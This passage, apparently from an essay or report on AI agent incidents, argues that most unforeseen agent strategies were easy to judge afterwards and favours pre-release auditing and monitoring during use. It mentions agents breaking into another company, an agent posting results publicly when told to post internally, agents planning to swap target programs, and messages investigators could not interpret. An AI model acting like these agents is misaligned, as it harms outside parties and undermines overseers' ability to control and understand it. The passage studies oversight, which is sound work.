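Nearly everything the overseers failed to foresee in these incidents was easy to judge afterwards. Nobody needs to understand the technical details to know that 700 agents should not break into another company, or that an agent told to post results internally should not post them in public. Many of the agents reached the same conclusion in their own reasoning. These strategies were unforeseen but recognisable, like the later clock in the hospital example and unlike the air conditioner.

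This counts in favour of methods that bring an agent's behaviour to somebody's attention, such as automated auditing before release and monitoring during use.

There were partial exceptions. The investigators could not work out what some of the messages meant, or whether the agents' plan to swap the target programs could have worked or rested on a misunderstanding. They attributed this to a lack of time. A specialist might well have found the answer in a few weeks, but that would have been too late for an overseer who had to decide within 30 minutes.

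No published incident clearly involves a strategy that people could not have judged from a full description. This is weak evidence that agents never choose such strategies, because people write incident reports only about behaviour they have recognised as wrong.
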